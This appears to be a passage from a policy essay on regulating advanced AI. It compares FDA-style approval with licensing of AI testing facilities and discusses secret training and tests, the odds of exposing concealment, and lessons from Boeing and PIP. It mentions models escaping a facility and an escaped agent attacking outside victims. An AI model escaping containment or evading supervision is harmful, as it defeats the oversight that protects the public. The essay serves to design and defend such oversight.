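Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a firm must test its product before taking a further step, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. The FDA's control of new drugs is the best-known example. They argue that approval regulation relies on conditions that advanced AI may not meet.

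An AI model is harder to supervise than a drug, partly because someone can change what the model does through further training or new tools, while a drug is a particular molecule. Drug regulators also know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can use trials to estimate how often they occur. Evaluators of AI models may be unable to put a probability on a known danger, and they may not have imagined others. Regulators usually know which firm makes a drug, and the firm would struggle to hide a trial because it has to register the drug and involve hospitals and outside scientists. An AI developer could train a model without telling anyone, although the company that supplied the computing power might notice.

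Even the FDA has incomplete information about the drugs it approves. Companies promised 85 further studies of drugs approved in 2008, but five years later they had completed only 26. Carpenter and Ezell expect that better tests, other forms of regulation and changes in the industry could make approval more workable for AI.

A licence for a facility avoids some of these difficulties, because the supervisor approves an identifiable network that it can test. But the supervisor can't calculate how much damage an unreleased model would do if it found another way out, so it has to judge how much protection to require. Secret tests are a bigger problem than secret training, because a hacking test needs far less computing power and a cloud company might not be able to distinguish it from ordinary work. Requiring both the client and the operator to report each test would make hiding one harder, but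 when a developer tests its own model, there is no separate client to report it.

Supervision can still make concealment riskier. Suppose hiding an escape leaves traces in the network records, the developer's session count, the deposited log fingerprint and a colleague's memory. If each of these four traces had an independent 20% chance of exposing the operator, the chance that at least one did so would be 59%. The fine needed to deter cheating over a $500,000 contract would then fall from $2.5 million to about $850,000. The traces are unlikely to be fully independent, because one dishonest manager might control several of them, so the fine needed would be somewhere between those two amounts.

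Supervision can also discourage carelessness. Drug companies have a strong reason to behave well in front of a regulator whose approval they will need for their next product, and Carpenter and Ezell note that this holds even for profitable firms. An operator that needs a new licence every year would have a similar reason to run its isolation checks. It would only have to believe that skipping a check might lose it the renewal, not that the supervisor sees everything.

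Boeing complicates this argument because it had needed the FAA's approval for decades. The incentive is weaker when the regulator relies on the company for expertise and the country relies on it for aircraft. A supervisor of AI facilities would be in a similar position if only one facility could test the most capable models. It could credibly threaten to close that facility only if there were spare capacity elsewhere.

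PIP also depended on keeping its certificate, yet it deceived its auditors for years until patients' ruptured implants exposed the fraud. Victims of an escaped agent may likewise notice what inspectors miss, as Hugging Face did, but may not know that the attack came from a test. A supervisor should therefore run a public reporting line and compare reports of unexplained attacks with the tests running at the time.
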